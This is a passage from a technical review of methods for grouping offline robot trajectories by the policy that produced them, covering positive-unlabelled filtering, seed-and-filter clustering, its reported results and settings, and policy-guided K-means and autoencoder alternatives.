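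The filter is a form of *positive-unlabelled learning*, which *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) defines as learning from some examples known to be positive and others that may be positive or negative. Medical records are a typical case, because they list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but seldom the ones a patient doesn't have. For the filter, a positive example is one that the seed's policy produced.

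Most methods in this field assume that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. A seed from the densest part of a cloud breaks that assumption because it leaves out the policy's less typical trajectories. The inner loop partly corrects this, since each pass can add trajectories somewhat further from the core and train the next filter on them.

Many of these methods also require the *class prior*, the share of positives in the data. Bekker and Davis explain that positive and unlabelled data alone cannot determine it, because an example may lack a label either because positives are rare or because few positives were labelled. In a mixture of six equally common policies, the class prior is 1/6 in the first round and 1/5 in the second, so anyone who knew these values would already know the number of policies.

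### Artificial negative examples

A classifier needs negative examples to contrast with the seed. Treating all the unlabelled trajectories as negative would often be wrong, because some come from the seed's policy. If 3,000 trajectories are split equally among six policies and a pure seed contains 100, then 400 of the 2,900 unlabelled trajectories come from the seed's policy. In the last round all of them do, so the classifier would be trained to separate trajectories that show the same behaviour.

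The team makes negatives by pairing states with actions that don't belong to them. There are three kinds:

- a state from the seed with an action from an unlabelled trajectory, or the reverse;
- a random state with a recorded action, or a recorded state with a random action;
- a random state with a random action.

Random pairs are easy to reject because a walker with random commands in all six motors looks nothing like a trained one. Pairs of the first kind are harder to reject because the state and the action are each realistic and only the combination is wrong. To reject them, the classifier has to learn which action goes with which state, a relationship that TAAT discards.

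PUBC makes negatives from seven combinations, two of the first kind, four of the second and one of the third. Each combination supplies the same number, and the total equals the number of positives. Some of these negatives are bound to be mislabelled, because a borrowed action may have come from the same policy in a similar state, which makes the resulting pair resemble a genuine one. Excluding exact copies of recorded pairs does little to remove these near-copies.

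### The loss function, and an error in print

The filter is a neural network $\mathcal{F}(s, a)$ that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The clustering paper prints its training objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_+}\left[-\log(1 - \mathcal{F}(s,a))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_-}\left[-\log \mathcal{F}(s,a)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_+$ holds the positive examples and $\mathcal{D}_-$ the negatives. This has the two terms the wrong way round. Minimising it pushes the output towards 0 on the seed and towards 1 on the artificial pairs. Yet *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* also describes trajectories that resemble the seed as getting higher scores, and the algorithm keeps those above the cut-off. The form that matches this description is

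$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_+}\left[-\log \mathcal{F}(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_-}\left[-\log(1 - \mathcal{F}(s,a))\right],$$

which is also how Wang and colleagues printed it for PUBC. An output of 0.9 on a positive example then costs 0.11, whereas in the swapped version it costs 2.30. The swap is probably a printing error, since a program that followed it and kept the high scorers would select the wrong trajectories.

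The correct form also shows what the scores mean. Let $p_+(s,a)$ be how often a pair occurs among the positives and $p_-(s,a)$ how often it occurs among the negatives. If both sets are the same size, the loss is lowest when

$$\mathcal{F}^*(s,a) = \frac{p_+(s,a)}{p_+(s,a) + p_-(s,a)}.$$

A pair that is twice as common in the seed as among the negatives gets a score of 0.67. The score depends on how the team made the negatives, so although they interpret it as a probability, 0.67 doesn't mean a two-in-three chance that the seed's policy produced the pair. This is one reason a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 is risky.

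PUBC's network compresses the state before combining it with the action. States usually contain many more numbers than actions, and the team found that a network fed both without this step tended to ignore the actions.

### From single steps to whole trajectories

Single steps are weak evidence for the filter, as they were for K-means, so it averages its output over all $T$ steps of a trajectory:

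$$\text{score}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{F}(s_t, a_t).$$

The method relies on the policy staying the same throughout each episode. When Wang and colleagues classified single steps instead, PUBC's accuracy on the real pushing data fell from 100 to 77.8 per cent, and training collapsed on the lifting data.

The method also uses *bagging*: it trains several classifiers on different random samples of the seed and combines their votes. PUBC uses three classifiers and takes a majority vote, while the clustering version weights the votes. Bagging helped less consistently than averaging. With a single classifier, accuracy on the lifting data fell from 99.2 to 92.8 per cent, but on the pushing data it stayed at 100.

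PUBC identified expert trajectories with an average accuracy of 99.6 per cent, compared with 89.7 and 88.3 per cent for two established positive-unlabelled methods. The comparison may be unfair to the older methods, because both require the class prior. It was about 50 per cent in the lifting data, but the team set it to 0.4 per cent, the relative size of the seed. In a benchmark by a different group, *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), no method was best on every dataset, and some early, simple ones did well.

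### Placing the cut-off at a dip

In the competition version, the team set the cut-off by hand, at 0.95 for lifting and 0.96 for pushing. They tuned it by training a policy on the selected data and measuring its performance. Someone with only old recordings cannot do this. Wang and colleagues describe a related fault in research on positive-unlabelled learning, where many algorithms are meant to work without known negatives but rely on a validation set that contains them.

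PUBC and the clustering method place the cut-off automatically. If the filter works, trajectories from the seed's policy have high scores and the rest have lower ones, so a histogram of the scores has at least two peaks with a dip between them. PUBC fits a tenth-order polynomial to the histogram to find the dip. The clustering method uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve $\varphi$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ scores $x_i$ and adds them up:

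$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nh} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The cut-off is the local minimum of this curve with the highest score. This choice makes sense when several other policies are present, because some may resemble the seed's policy more than others do, producing several peaks at lower scores. Only the peak at the highest scores should belong to the seed's policy. But if that peak has a small accidental dip, the rule splits a single behaviour in two.

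When Wang and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 0.5 instead of letting it move, training collapsed on the real robot's pushing and lifting data. On the four simulated Humanoid datasets, the fixed cut-off worked as well as the moving one, presumably because the peaks lay far apart on either side of 0.5.

The trajectories above the cut-off form the new seed, and the method trains a fresh filter on them. PUBC stops when fewer than about 2 per cent of the memberships change from one pass to the next.

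### Knowing when to stop

The low-scoring group contains the behaviours still to be found. It shrinks each round and should be almost empty when only one behaviour is left. The clustering method stops when the density curve has no lower peak or when the group falls below a set size. Depending on the task, that size is between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the whole dataset, which is 3 to 60 trajectories in a dataset of 3,000.

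The method therefore outputs the number of clusters, which equals the number of rounds completed. Unlike a silhouette search, it can return a single cluster. If all the recordings come from one policy, the first round should produce one high peak and the method should stop there.

The analyst still has to set a minimum group size. If the minimum is 2 per cent of the data, a behaviour that makes up 1 per cent will never get its own round. The printed algorithm also does not assign the last few low-scoring trajectories to any cluster.

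### Two rounds on a small dataset

Suppose a robot arm handles ten parts per episode, some red and some blue. Policy P pushes each red part right (action 0.6) and leaves blue parts alone (action 0). Policy Q leaves red parts alone (action 0) and pushes each blue part left (action −0.6). Of the twelve episodes, P produced seven, which contain 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7 red parts, and Q produced five, which contain 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

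An episode's TAAT depends on how many parts are red. P's values are 0.18, 0.24, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.42, and Q's values range from −0.42 to −0.18 in steps of 0.06. With so few episodes, groups of three are large enough. The tightest group is P's three episodes at 0.30, and adding its two nearest neighbours gives a seed of five episodes, all from P.

**Round 1.** The positives are the pairs (red, 0.6) and (blue, 0), equally often. To keep the arithmetic short, take only negatives of the first kind, which combine states and actions from the seed and the other seven episodes. Among these negatives, (red, 0.6) has a frequency of 0.16 and (blue, 0) has 0.25. The ideal filter outputs are therefore

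$$\mathcal{F}^*(\text{red}, 0.6) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.16} \approx 0.76, \qquad \mathcal{F}^*(\text{blue}, 0) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.67.$$

Q's pairs, (red, 0) and (blue, −0.6), never occur in the seed, so they score 0. P's episodes average between 0.69 and 0.73, and Q's all average 0. The cut-off falls between the two groups, so P's two remaining episodes join the seed. A second pass changes nothing, and the seven episodes become the first cluster. The low-scoring group still has five episodes, so the method continues.

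In round 2, only Q's episodes remain. The seed is a group of three neighbours, say those with 4, 5 and 6 red parts. (red, 0) and (blue, −0.6) each have a frequency of 0.5 among the positives and 0.25 among the negatives, so both score 0.67, and so does every episode. The scores form one peak with no low-scoring group, so the method stops with two clusters, which is the correct number.

### What an impure seed does

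Now suppose that the first seed of five includes some of Q's episodes. The same calculation, with the number of red and blue parts in the seed kept equal, gives these scores:

| Seed in round 1 | Scores of P's episodes | Scores of Q's episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from P | 0.69–0.73 | 0 |
| 4 from P, 1 from Q | 0.65–0.69 | 0.35–0.44 |
| 3 from P, 2 from Q | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |

With one wrong episode in the seed, Q's scores rise sharply but stay clearly below P's. The cut-off falls in the gap, so the wrong episode drops out and the next pass starts from a pure seed. With two wrong episodes, Q's best episode scores higher than P's worst, and there is no longer a real dip between the two groups. The filter will probably accept all twelve episodes. If it does, the low-scoring group is empty, and the method stops after one round and reports one behaviour instead of two.

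If the data contained other policies, the method would remove P and Q together as one cluster, and the final count would be one too low. Later rounds can't correct this because they use only the trajectories that remain. Trajectories that the filter wrongly rejects can also cause errors in later rounds, because they stay in the data and may end up in another behaviour's seed or be dense enough to form an extra cluster.

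The recovery in the middle row is possible only because each pass scores every trajectory again and can remove trajectories from the seed. PUBC works this way, replacing the old positives with the newly selected ones. The clustering paper describes adding trajectories to the seed, but its pseudocode updates the whole membership. A version that only added trajectories would keep the wrong episode permanently. *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) criticises methods that train on their own predicted labels for this kind of fault. These methods treat the starting labels as perfect, so mistakes in them spread to the predictions, and they don't revise a predicted label once it is in the training set.

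Re-scoring doesn't always rescue such a method. *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, a 2021 paper on dividing images into regions, describes a model that the researchers retrained from scratch on its own predictions. *Segmentation with mixed supervision* (2021) reports that its results got worse over successive rounds as errors built up. On the robot, the errors first grew and then shrank. Wang and colleagues obtained the true labels for the lifting data after the competition, and counted what PUBC had kept after each pass out of 1,198 expert and 1,197 weaker trajectories:

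| Pass | Expert trajectories kept | Weaker ones kept by mistake | Share of kept trajectories that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1,005 | 97 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1,195 | 37 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 1,194 | 9 | 0.7% |

The second pass found most of the expert's data but also made 97 mistakes, most of which the next two passes removed. The seed was never less than 91 per cent pure, well above the 80 per cent pure seed that recovers in the example. These results therefore give little evidence about seeds that start out heavily mixed.

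Heavily mixed seeds are most likely when two policies have similar average actions. The extreme case is the earlier pair of sorting policies that treat red and blue parts in opposite ways, so both have an average action of zero. With a pure seed, the ideal filter would score the first policy's episodes at 0.67 and the second's at 0. But the density search will tend to return a seed that mixes the two policies evenly. The positives and the artificial negatives then contain the same pairs in the same proportions, so every trajectory scores 0.5 and the method finds only one behaviour. Hu and colleagues avoid the density search by training a behaviour-cloning policy for each group and moving each trajectory to the policy most likely to have generated it.

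## How well does seed-and-filter perform, and what must still be set by hand?

The main evidence on seed-and-filter comes from *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024), written by the team that designed the method. They ran it on the same ten datasets as K-means, without giving it the labels or the number of policies. Eight datasets came from simulated tasks and contained six policies each (two expert, two intermediate and two weak). The other two came from real-robot tasks and contained an expert and a weaker policy each.

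They then repeated the test on two harder versions of the data. In the unbalanced version, the six policies' shares were in the ratio 5:5:3:3:1:1, and the real robot's two policies were in the ratio 5:1. In the noisy version, the team added random errors to the states and actions. Half of the noise was uniform and half Gaussian, with a size of 5 to 20 per cent of the full range of values. The scores are ARI values:

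| Task | Equal shares | Unbalanced | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.971 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Walker2D | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.965 |
| Humanoid | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.982 |
| Hand: hammer | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Hand: door | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| Hand: pen | 0.984 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| Real robot: push | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.978 |
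| Real robot: lift | 0.961 | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

K-means on trajectory averages had a mean of 0.753, even when given the true number of policies. Seed-and-filter's improvement over K-means varies widely between tasks. On the Hopper, K-means already scored 0.991, so there was little room to improve. On the two real-robot tasks, seed-and-filter raised the mean from 0.405 to 0.979, probably because the filter uses the states as well as the actions.

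Lifting the cube was the weakest task in all three versions. To see how many errors its scores represent, suppose the method found two groups and put equal numbers of trajectories in the wrong group in each direction. If the policies' shares are $a$ and $b$, and a share $x$ of all trajectories goes astray each way, then for a large dataset

$$\mathrm{ARI} \approx 1 - \frac{2x(1-2x)}{S(1-S)}, \qquad S = a^2 + b^2.$$

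When the policies contribute equal numbers of trajectories, an ARI of 0.961 means that about 1 per cent of trajectories are in the wrong group. When the ratio is 5:1, an ARI of 0.921 means that about 1.6 per cent are. Half of those errors are trajectories from the rarer policy, so nearly 5 per cent of that policy's trajectories are in the wrong group.

The noise test is probably milder than it looks. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging removes most of it. A motor command runs from −1 to 1, so noise of 20 per cent has a standard deviation of 0.4, and over 400 steps the error in the average is 0.4/√400 = 0.02. A miscalibrated sensor that reads 10 per cent too high for a whole episode would be a harder test, because averaging doesn't remove that error.

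### Did the method find the right number of policies?

The team describes the method as estimating the number of clusters, but their results table contains only ARI scores. A high ARI limits how wrong the count can be without fixing it exactly. The next table gives the ARI that a grouping would get if it were perfect apart from one mistake:

| Mistake | Policies' shares | Groups found | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
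| Two policies merged | equal | 5 | 0.82 |
| One policy split in half | equal | 7 | 0.95 |
| A tenth of one policy's trajectories split off | equal | 7 | 0.98 |
| A rare policy merged with one of the commonest | 5:5:3:3:1:1 | 5 | 0.91 |
| A rare policy merged with a middling one | 5:5:3:3:1:1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| The two rare policies merged | 5:5:3:3:1:1 | 5 | 0.98 |

When the policies had equal shares of the data, every simulated task scored at least 0.971, so the method is very unlikely to have merged two whole policies or split one in half. It could still have produced a small seventh group on the Ant (0.971) or the pen (0.984).

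The unbalanced scores are weaker evidence that the method found the right number of policies. Two policies each make up only 1/18 of the data, so they contribute very few of the pairs that ARI counts. A method that never separated them would still score 0.98, higher than the Humanoid result of 0.976. The pen's score of 0.937 is low enough for a rare policy to have been merged with a mid-sized one. Scattered errors could also explain both scores, and only the number of groups found on each dataset would show which explanation is right.

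### The settings that replace K

An analyst who uses seed-and-filter doesn't choose $K$ but does have to choose several other numbers:

| Setting | Value used | If too low | If too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the random groups | 6 | Chance produces tight groups from mixed policies | No group drawn is pure |
| Number of groups drawn | 1,000,000 | No group drawn is pure | The search takes longer |
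| Neighbourhood that forms the seed | 2–6% of the data | The filter has too little to learn from | Other policies enter the seed |
| Stopping limit | 0.1–2% of the data | Leftover errors count as a behaviour | A rare behaviour goes uncounted |

The density curve that sets the cut-off also has a smoothing width. A narrow one creates accidental dips, and a wide one can hide a real dip between two similar policies.

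The team used a group size of six and a million draws throughout. They adjusted the neighbourhood and the stopping limit, and they list the key settings for each dataset on the project's website. This weakens the claim that the method counts behaviours automatically, because the stopping limit determines when counting ends, and its highest value is twenty times its lowest. The team had the true labels for all ten datasets, and the paper gives no rule for choosing a limit without them. Anyone who adjusts the limit until they get the expected number of clusters has supplied $K$ indirectly.

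Using a single stopping limit of, say, 3 per cent of the data would probably not have changed where any run stopped. Whenever the limit ended a run, the leftover group was smaller than 2 per cent, while the rarest behaviour in any of the tests made up 5.6 per cent. The team could have confirmed this by running all ten datasets with one fixed limit, but they published no such test. They varied the group size to see how it affected the purity of the seed, but their other robustness tests changed the data rather than the settings.

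A stopping limit is also easier to choose sensibly than $K$. An analyst who doesn't know how many behaviours a dataset contains may still know that any behaviour rarer than one episode in a hundred doesn't matter for their purpose.

### How a rare behaviour gets lost

Suppose a dataset has 3,000 trajectories. Five policies produced 590 each, and a sixth produced the remaining 50. The filter makes no mistakes, and the stopping limit is 2 per cent, or 60 trajectories.

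The first four rounds remove 590 trajectories each, after which 640 remain. The fifth round accepts another 590 and gives low scores to the remaining 50. Since 50 is below the limit, the method treats this as the final round and reports five behaviours. With a limit of 0.1 per cent, or 3 trajectories, it would run a sixth round and find the last policy.

But with the lower limit, an imperfect filter can make the method search for behaviours that don't exist. Suppose there are only five policies, and the filter wrongly rejects ten trajectories in the last round. Ten is above the limit of 3, so the method searches for a sixth behaviour. A single limit can't work for both datasets if the filter's errors in one outnumber the trajectories of the rare behaviour in the other.

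In the first example, the rare policy also has too few trajectories to fill a seed. Even a 2 per cent seed needs 60 trajectories, so at least ten would have to come from other policies, as long as those policies had any left.

The loss barely lowers the ARI, which is still 0.98 if the 50 trajectories end up in the fifth cluster. None of the team's tests included a behaviour this rare, so the results don't show how the method handles an occasional fault or an unusual strategy. Anyone looking for such behaviours should inspect the leftover trajectories by hand, which is feasible when there are only a few dozen.

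### Computing cost and episode boundaries

The team lists the amount of computation as a limitation, because the method has to train many neural networks. They had earlier presented PUBC, the single-behaviour version of the filter, as quick to train, but clustering repeats that training for every behaviour. In PUBC, Wang and colleagues trained an odd number of classifiers in each pass to avoid tied votes. If clustering used three per pass, six behaviours with three or four passes each would require 54 to 72 networks, whereas k-means on trajectory averages trains none. The number of networks grows in proportion to the number of behaviours, so a dataset with a hundred behaviours would need about a thousand networks.

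The other limitation they acknowledge is that the method requires a known end point for each trajectory, because the seed search and the filter both average over whole trajectories. A log from a robot that runs all day may have no marked episodes.

Cutting such a log into windows of equal length would help, but the choice of length involves a trade-off. If the controller changes every 1,000 steps on average and the windows are 300 steps long, about 30 per cent of them will contain a change. Their average actions and scores will lie between those of the two controllers, which fills in the dip that the cut-off depends on. Windows of 50 steps reduce that share to about 5 per cent but make the averages about 2.4 times (√6) as noisy, even if successive steps are independent.

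### Do the separated data train better policies?

Wang and colleagues wanted the clusters mainly as training data. For each of the eight simulated tasks, they trained one policy on each cluster and compared the best one with a policy trained on the pooled data. They left out the real robot because they had no access to it for testing.

They did this with behaviour cloning and with three offline reinforcement learning algorithms that also use the rewards. Critic regularized regression (CRR) is a form of cloning that gives more weight to actions it estimates to be better. TD3PlusBC adds a cloning term to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of actions in a way meant to avoid overrating uncommon ones. The scores are on a normalised scale, from 20 test episodes and three random seeds per result:

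| Algorithm | Best policy from a cluster | Policy from pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.902 | 0.627 |
| CRR | 0.801 | 0.530 |
| TD3PlusBC | 0.799 | 0.635 |
| IQL | 0.874 | 0.669 |

(These means give the locomotion and hand tasks equal weight. Counting all eight tasks equally, the behaviour cloning scores are 0.901 and 0.624.)

Training on the best cluster beat training on the pool with all four algorithms, although the pool had six times as much data. But some of the gap in the table would exist even if mixing behaviours did no harm, because the best cluster probably comes from an expert, while the pool is two-thirds intermediate and weak data. In the hammer task, the two experts' mean scores were 16,420 and 17,938, the intermediate policies' were 2,944 and 3,801, and the weak ones' were slightly below zero. A perfect imitator that copied one of these six policies, chosen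 at random in each episode, would average about 6,788, or 38 per cent of the better expert's score, without ever confusing one behaviour with another.

Choosing the best of six policies also raises the clusters' score a little through luck. The choice requires test runs, so someone with only old recordings and no rewards could separate the behaviours but wouldn't know which cluster to use.

Training on the pooled data gave better results in 4 of the 32 comparisons. With TD3PlusBC, the pool did better on the Humanoid (0.698 against 0.588), the HalfCheetah (0.829 against 0.813) and the pen (0.958 against 0.948). With CRR, it did better on the Humanoid (0.566 against 0.487). The HalfCheetah and pen differences mean little with three seeds, but the Humanoid differences are larger and appear with both algorithms. Both algorithms use rewards to favour better actions, so weak data may harm them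 less, and the Humanoid may benefit from the greater volume and variety. Behaviour cloning never did better on the pool. The team also warns that a cluster can be too small to train a policy well.

A smaller experiment by the same team comes closer to isolating the effect of mixing. For Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, the team collected data from three policies of similar skill, whose mean scores were within 8 per cent of each other on every task. They trained the same four algorithms on each policy's data separately and on all three combined. The agents trained on combined data generally learned more slowly and less steadily and performed worse in the end, despite having more data. Weak demonstrations can't explain this, so the experiment is better evidence for separating behaviours than the larger comparison. However, the team reports the results as learning curves, with only five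 test episodes behind each point, and the experiment covers no hand tasks.

Neither experiment shows how much of the 0.275 advantage in behaviour cloning comes from removing the conflict between behaviours. The team could have measured this on their main datasets by comparing a policy cloned from only the two experts' pooled trajectories with one cloned from a single expert's cluster. They also didn't compare clustering with a learner designed for mixed data. Hu and colleagues mention diffusion models as one such option, because these can represent several actions for the same state instead of averaging them.

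### Code, replications and later work

The team released the code and datasets, so other researchers could check the results, but no other group appears to have replicated them. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* also appears to have no journal or conference version; the computer science bibliography dblp listed it only as a preprint. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient Learning of Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Learning Techniques* (Wang, 2024), includes data clustering, filtering and augmentation among several ways to improve training data for robots.

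Later researchers have cited the method, but there is no sign that they have used it. Hu and colleagues cite it as related work in a 2025 preprint, and presented the work at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026. But they also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously developed an algorithm specifically for grouping trajectories by policy. They compared their own two methods with four others, but not with seed-and-filter. Their scores can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 paper, because Hu and colleagues report NMI instead of ARI and their locomotion datasets mix two policies instead of six.

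## Can trajectories be grouped by the policy that produced them?

Seed-and-filter selects its first trajectories by average action, so it fails on two sorting policies whose actions both average zero. Hu and colleagues instead group two trajectories together if one policy could plausibly have produced both, however different they look. Suppose a robot handles only red parts in one episode and only blue parts in another. The two recordings may share no actions, but the rule "move red parts right and blue parts left" accounts for both. Conversely, two almost identical recordings belong in different groups if the robot moved the same red part right in one and left in the other.

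For deterministic policies, the test can be strict. Two trajectories conflict if they contain the same state with different actions:

$$d(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some state has different actions in } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This measure is not a true distance. If trajectory $x$ moves a red part right, $y$ moves a red part left, and $z$ contains only blue parts, then $z$ is at distance 0 from both $x$ and $y$, but $x$ and $y$ are at distance 1 from each other. K-means can't use this measure because it relies on ordinary space, where two points that coincide with a third must coincide with each other. More than one grouping can also be valid, since $z$ could go in either group.

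The strict test also fails on continuous data. The walker's state has 17 numbers, and exactly the same state will hardly ever occur twice, so the test would find no conflicts. A single, sufficiently erratic policy could have produced all the recordings. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how probable a trajectory's actions are under a neural network policy learned from the rest of the group. Such networks usually act alike in similar states, so they fit a group poorly when its trajectories show different actions in similar states.

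### From trajectory likelihood to an objective

The probability that policy $\pi$ produces a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting state, the policy's chance of choosing each action, and the environment's chance of moving to each next state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\tau \mid \pi) = \log \rho(s_1) + \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

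The first and last terms describe the environment, so they are the same for every policy and cancel when an analyst compares two candidate policies for the same trajectory. The analyst therefore doesn't need a model of the robot's physics, which would be much harder to learn than its policy.

Hu and colleagues reach their objective through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They minimise the divergence of a mixture of $K$ policies, $\hat{P}$, from the distribution of recorded trajectories, $P$:

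$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat{P}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\left[\log P(\tau) - \log \hat{P}(\tau)\right].$$

The data fix the first term, so only the second matters, and minimising the divergence means maximising the average of $\log \hat{P}(\tau)$. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ is in cluster $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each trajectory has exactly one non-zero weight, so its mixture reduces to the probability under one policy. Dropping the environment's terms leaves

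$$J(W, \pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij} \sum_{t} \log \pi_j(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

The task is to find the grouping $W$ and the policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K$ that make $J$ as large as possible.

The link with K-means is close. Suppose each policy chooses its action from a bell curve around a predicted action $\pi_j(s)$, and every curve has the same width. Maximising $J$ then means minimising the squared differences between recorded and predicted actions. This is the K-means objective with a function of the state in place of each fixed centre. If the policies had to ignore the state and always predict the same action $c_j$, the error for one trajectory of length $T$ would be

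$$\sum_{t} \lVert a_t - c_j \rVert^2 = \sum_{t} \lVert a_t - \bar{a} \rVert^2 + T\,\lVert \bar{a} - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the trajectory's average action. The first term on the right is the same for every cluster, so only the average action affects the choice. For trajectories of equal length, K-means on TAAT vectors is therefore the special case in which no policy can respond to the state. That is why it can't separate policies that differ only in their responses.

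For continuous actions, Hu and colleagues' networks output both the centre and the width of the curve, so clusters can differ in width, unlike in K-means.

### Policy-Guided K-means on a small example

Hu and colleagues call their main algorithm *Policy-Guided K-means* (PG-Kmeans). It starts by assigning trajectories to $k$ clusters at random and then alternates between two steps:

1. Train one policy per cluster by behaviour cloning on that cluster's trajectories.
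2. Move each trajectory to the cluster whose policy gives its actions the highest probability.

It stops when no trajectory moves or when it reaches a set number of cycles.

In the sorting example that the earlier methods failed on, policy A moves red parts right and blue parts left, and policy B does the reverse. Each policy produced three episodes, each with two red and two blue parts. Suppose the random start puts episodes A1, A2 and B1 in cluster 1, and A3, B2 and B3 in cluster 2.

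Two of the three episodes in cluster 1 follow A's rule, so its cloned policy gives each of A's actions a probability of 2/3 and each of B's a probability of 1/3. Cluster 2's policy reverses these probabilities. Episode A3 has four actions, so its log-likelihood is $4 \ln(1/3) = -4.39$ under the policy of its current cluster, 2, and $4 \ln(2/3) = -1.62$ under cluster 1's policy. A3 therefore moves to cluster 1, and B1 moves to cluster 2 for the same reason.

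| Stage | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies trained on the random start | A1, A2, B1 | A3, B2, B3 | −15.3 |
| Trajectories reassigned | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 | −9.7 |
| Policies retrained | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3 | 0 |

Both policies now predict every action in their clusters with certainty, and nothing moves again.

With a different starting assignment, the algorithm can fail to separate the two policies. If cluster 1 starts with A1 and B1 and cluster 2 with the other four episodes, each cluster contains equal numbers of episodes from both policies. Both cloned policies then give every action a probability of 1/2. Each episode is equally likely under either one, so no episode changes cluster and the algorithm stops immediately with $J = -16.6$.

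Hu and colleagues deal with bad starts using a method they call best-of-N, which runs the algorithm several times and keeps the run with the highest $J$. In the example, it would keep a run that ends at 0 over one that ends at −16.6. Choosing a run this way doesn't require true labels, so the method can be used with only the recordings.

They also prove that PG-Kmeans stops after a finite number of cycles, using an argument much like the one for K-means. The proof assumes that retraining always finds the best possible policy for each cluster. Every cycle in which a trajectory moves then raises $J$, so no grouping can occur twice. But a neural network trained by gradient descent may miss the best policy, in which case $J$ can fall and an old grouping can return. Hu and colleagues list the lack of convergence guarantees among their methods' limitations, though in their experiments the algorithm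 always settled within 20 cycles. As the second start shows, settling does not mean that the grouping is correct.

### Starting with too many clusters

PG-Kmeans trains a separate network for each cluster. If a cluster is small, its network can memorise the few trajectories in it, which then stay in the wrong cluster because no other network predicts them as well. A small cluster can also lose all its trajectories. In other runs, trajectories from two policies end up in the same cluster and never separate.

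Hu and colleagues found that starting with slightly more clusters than the true number helps, because trajectories from two policies are then less likely to end up in the same cluster. One policy's trajectories may then be split across several clusters, so a second procedure merges similar clusters. It measures similarity by how probable the trajectories are under the clusters' policies.

The merging procedure in PG-Kmeans takes the target number of clusters, $k^*$, as an input. Starting from $k$ clusters, it performs exactly $k - k^*$ merges, or none if $k^*$ is not supplied. PG-Kmeans can therefore correct a wrong starting count when given $k^*$, but it does not estimate the number of clusters itself.

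The objective $J$ can't be used to choose the number of clusters. In the sorting example, putting A1 in one cluster, A2 and A3 in a second, and B's three episodes in a third gives $J = 0$, the same value as with two clusters. Adding a cluster never lowers the best achievable $J$, just as adding a centre never raises the lowest achievable K-means error.

The change in $J$ at each merge would be more informative. Joining the two clusters of A's episodes leaves $J$ unchanged, while joining all of A's episodes with B's lowers it by 16.6. An analyst could keep merging until $J$ dropped sharply. But on real data every merge lowers $J$, so the analyst would have to decide how large a drop to allow, and Hu and colleagues give no rule for this.

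If some clusters empty on their own, the number left may also indicate how many policies there are. In one set of experiments on two-policy data, the team started with four clusters, and two still held trajectories at the end. But some of their other runs put almost all the trajectories in one cluster, which is also what a correct result would look like for recordings from a single policy.

### One network instead of many

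The same team's second method, the *Centroid-Attracted Autoencoder* (CAAE), replaces the separate policies with one shared network. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the input from it. In CAAE, an encoder compresses a whole trajectory into a code $z$, and a decoder predicts the action taken in each state from $z$ and that state.

The decoder already has the state, so the code is useful only for adding what the state leaves out, mainly how this agent responds. For the sorting robot, one bit would be enough to distinguish "red right" from "red left". The encoder also gives different weights to different parts of the trajectory, because Hu and colleagues found that a continuous stretch of steps usually gives the best clue to the policy.

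The training loss pulls each code towards the nearest of $k$ learned centres $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_k$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{t} \log p(a_{i,t} \mid z_i, s_{i,t}) + \alpha \min_j \lVert \mu_j - z_i \rVert^2\right) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} \min\{1, \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2\}.$$

The first term measures how badly the decoder predicts the actions, the second is the pull towards a centre, and the last lowers the loss as centres move apart, up to a distance of one unit. Without the last term, the network could shrink all codes and centres by the same factor and enlarge the decoder's first weights to compensate. Predictions would stay the same while the second term fell towards zero, and all the centres would end up at nearly the same point. Adding the last term raised the score on Walker2D from 0.65 to 0.88 and made little difference on most other tasks.

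CAAE still requires $k$ to be set in advance. It has no merging step, and its scores on Ant and HalfCheetah fell steadily as $k$ increased from 4 to 8.

### Soft assignment in SORL

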